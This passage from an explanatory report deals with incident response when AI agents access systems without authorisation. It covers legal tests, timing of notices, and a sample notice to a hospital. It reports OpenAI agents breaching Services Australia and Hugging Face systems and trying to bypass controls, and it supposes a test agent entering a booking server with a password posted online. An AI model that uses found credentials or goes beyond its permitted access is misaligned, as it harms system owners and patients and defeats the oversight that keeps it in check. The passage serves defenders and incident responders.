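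HIPAA makes an exception when a member of an organisation's workforce looks at records unintentionally, in good faith and within the scope of their authority. The rule defines the workforce as people, though an organisation could argue that its agent acted for an employee. An agent that went looking for a password would still have trouble meeting the "scope of authority" condition.

Criminal law is often narrower. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't violated the main federal hacking law, because using the database for a bad purpose didn't exceed his permitted access. By the same reasoning, an agent that misused its assigned password might not have violated that law, while one that used a stranger's exposed key might have.

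Australia's main computer offences usually also require that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI says it didn't intend the access. The Australian taskforce was asked to consider whether anyone had committed an offence, so responders shouldn't call the incident criminal or lawful before the taskforce reports.

Motive can also affect whether an incident must be reported. One DORA trigger is successful, malicious and unauthorised access to systems that support critical services. An agent that breaks into a bank while trying to finish a research task may have no malicious person behind it, so this trigger might not apply. The bank might still have to report under the thresholds for clients, downtime or cost. It also usually can't know on the first day that the intruder was an agent with no malicious intent behind it.

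The simplest test for a responder is whether the system's owner had given this agent this access for this purpose. If the answer is no or unknown, the access should count as unauthorised until the owner says otherwise. OpenAI instead applied its own disclosure criterion and decided that the case of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare fell below it. Attempts to bypass controls there had failed, and the downloaded data appeared to be public. OpenAI may have been right about the data, but only the institute could confirm what it had meant to publish, and a warning about the failed attempts could also have helped it.

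### Early notice or complete notice?

The arguments for waiting are that a first account is often wrong and that too many notices wear people out. Some evidence supports the second. In September 2018, a few months after GDPR took effect, a deputy commissioner at Britain's data protection regulator said its breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week. In about a third of cases, callers decided after talking to staff that their breach didn't need reporting. Those calls took up the regulator's staff time, but they also settled doubtful cases with little effort.

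In May 2024 the head of the SEC division responsible for company filings asked American companies to report incidents they had not found to be material in a different part of the form from material ones. He still encouraged voluntary disclosure, but he was worried that investors would mistake minor incidents for important ones if both appeared in the same place.

Notifying those affected also has measurable benefits. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared American states before and after they adopted breach notification laws, and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average. The study measured the effect on consumers, not the value of giving notice quickly or of telling the owner of a breached system.

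The costs of a needless notice and a missed one depend heavily on who receives it, so the escalation rule from the previous section can give a different cut-off for each recipient. Suppose a needless private warning to a system's owner wastes $5,000 of staff time, and a missed one causes $500,000 in avoidable loss. The warning is worthwhile when the chance of a serious problem exceeds about 1%. Writing to 40,000 customers might cost $200,000 in letters and calls, and prevent $2 million in losses if the agent read all their records. The cut-off is then about 9%, so it can make sense to warn the owner today and decide about the customers next week.

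Legal deadlines and evidence that someone is already misusing the data both override this calculation of how certain to be before telling others. Regulators, like the owner, can be told with less certainty than customers, because regulators expect incomplete reports. Under the European guidance, there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

Evidence can be lost while a responder waits to tell others. Suppose Services Australia kept the portal's logs for 90 days. Entries from 19 June would have expired on 17 September, one week after the email arrived and five days before the agency asked OpenAI for details. A warning on 15 August would have given the agency more than a month to copy them.

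Waiting also gives others more time to exploit a flaw. Services Australia was still fixing the portal in mid-September, so the flaw was probably usable throughout the 29 days that OpenAI held its findings. A private warning wouldn't have exposed the flaw, though there was good reason not to publish it during that time.

Even after at least 29 days, OpenAI's email contained a statement about credentials that OpenAI had to replace. A preliminary notice on 15 August might have contained the same error, but Services Australia could have examined its own server and corrected the error sooner.

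Some reviews take so long that it isn't practical to finish them before notifying others. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations while it was still examining about 50 petabytes of data and runs going back to November 2025.

Hugging Face took the opposite course in July, when it announced its breach and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Within four days, Hugging Face and OpenAI had connected their investigations. The public notice was not the only reason, since OpenAI was also following an alert in its own systems. But a private company has no other way to reach an unknown organisation that holds the rest of the evidence.

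Hugging Face had described a malicious dataset as the way into its systems, while OpenAI's later account referred to stolen credentials and an unknown flaw. Disagreement between two partial notices is awkward for the companies, but it gives investigators a specific question to resolve.

### What a first notice should contain

A first notice needs the established facts, the ceiling, the gaps in the evidence and the date of the next update. Suppose a company's test agent used a password it had found online to enter a hospital's booking server. The company could write to the hospital on the same evening:

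"Between 14:10 and 16:40 today, an AI agent that we were testing used your booking server without permission. It signed in with a password that someone had posted online. Our transcript shows that it opened 60 booking records, whose reference numbers are attached. The password appears to open all 9,000 records, and our transcript has a gap from 15:05 to 15:50, so we can't rule out that the agent read the rest. We have stopped the agent, but the password may still work. Please cancel it and save your server's logs for today. We will send an update by noon tomorrow, even if we have learned nothing new."

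The hospital can act on this without waiting for the investigation, because it knows which log to save, which 45 minutes to examine first, and which password to cancel. It can use the reference numbers to check the 60 records itself. If the company already knows the addresses the agent connected from, it should include them, because they help the hospital tell the agent's requests from those of ordinary users.

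A notice that gives only the floor can mislead even when everything in it is true. In October 2024 the SEC fined the communications company Avaya $1 million for how it had described an earlier breach. Avaya told investors that the intruder had accessed a limited number of emails, when it knew the intruder had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage. Leaving out the ceiling is a milder form of the same omission. Readers will take "The agent opened 60 records" as a final count unless the notice adds that the agent may have opened another 8,940.

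The company should state the ceiling together with the condition it depends on, such as "provided the agent used no other password". It should also avoid guessing at the agent's motive, because the hospital doesn't need to know it to protect its patients.

The company should both write to and phone the hospital's security team, and ask someone to confirm that they have read the notice. If nobody confirms within an hour or two, it can try a national cybersecurity agency or another senior contact. The warning in the Medicare case went unread for almost 36 hours, which is almost half the 72 hours GDPR allows for notification.

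The same facts can go to a regulator with the legal details added, including when the company became aware. A message to patients should be plainer and wait until the hospital can tell them what to do, unless the law or a continuing danger requires it sooner. All versions should give the same figures. OpenAI's public account in September left out the file that its private email had mentioned, and that difference alone caused a dispute about what had happened.

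An update should put any correction first, because readers might miss it halfway down a new list. For example, it could begin, "We previously reported no evidence that the agent took credentials. We have now found that it took two, and you should replace both." The company should number and date each version so the hospital's staff can tell which one they acted on.
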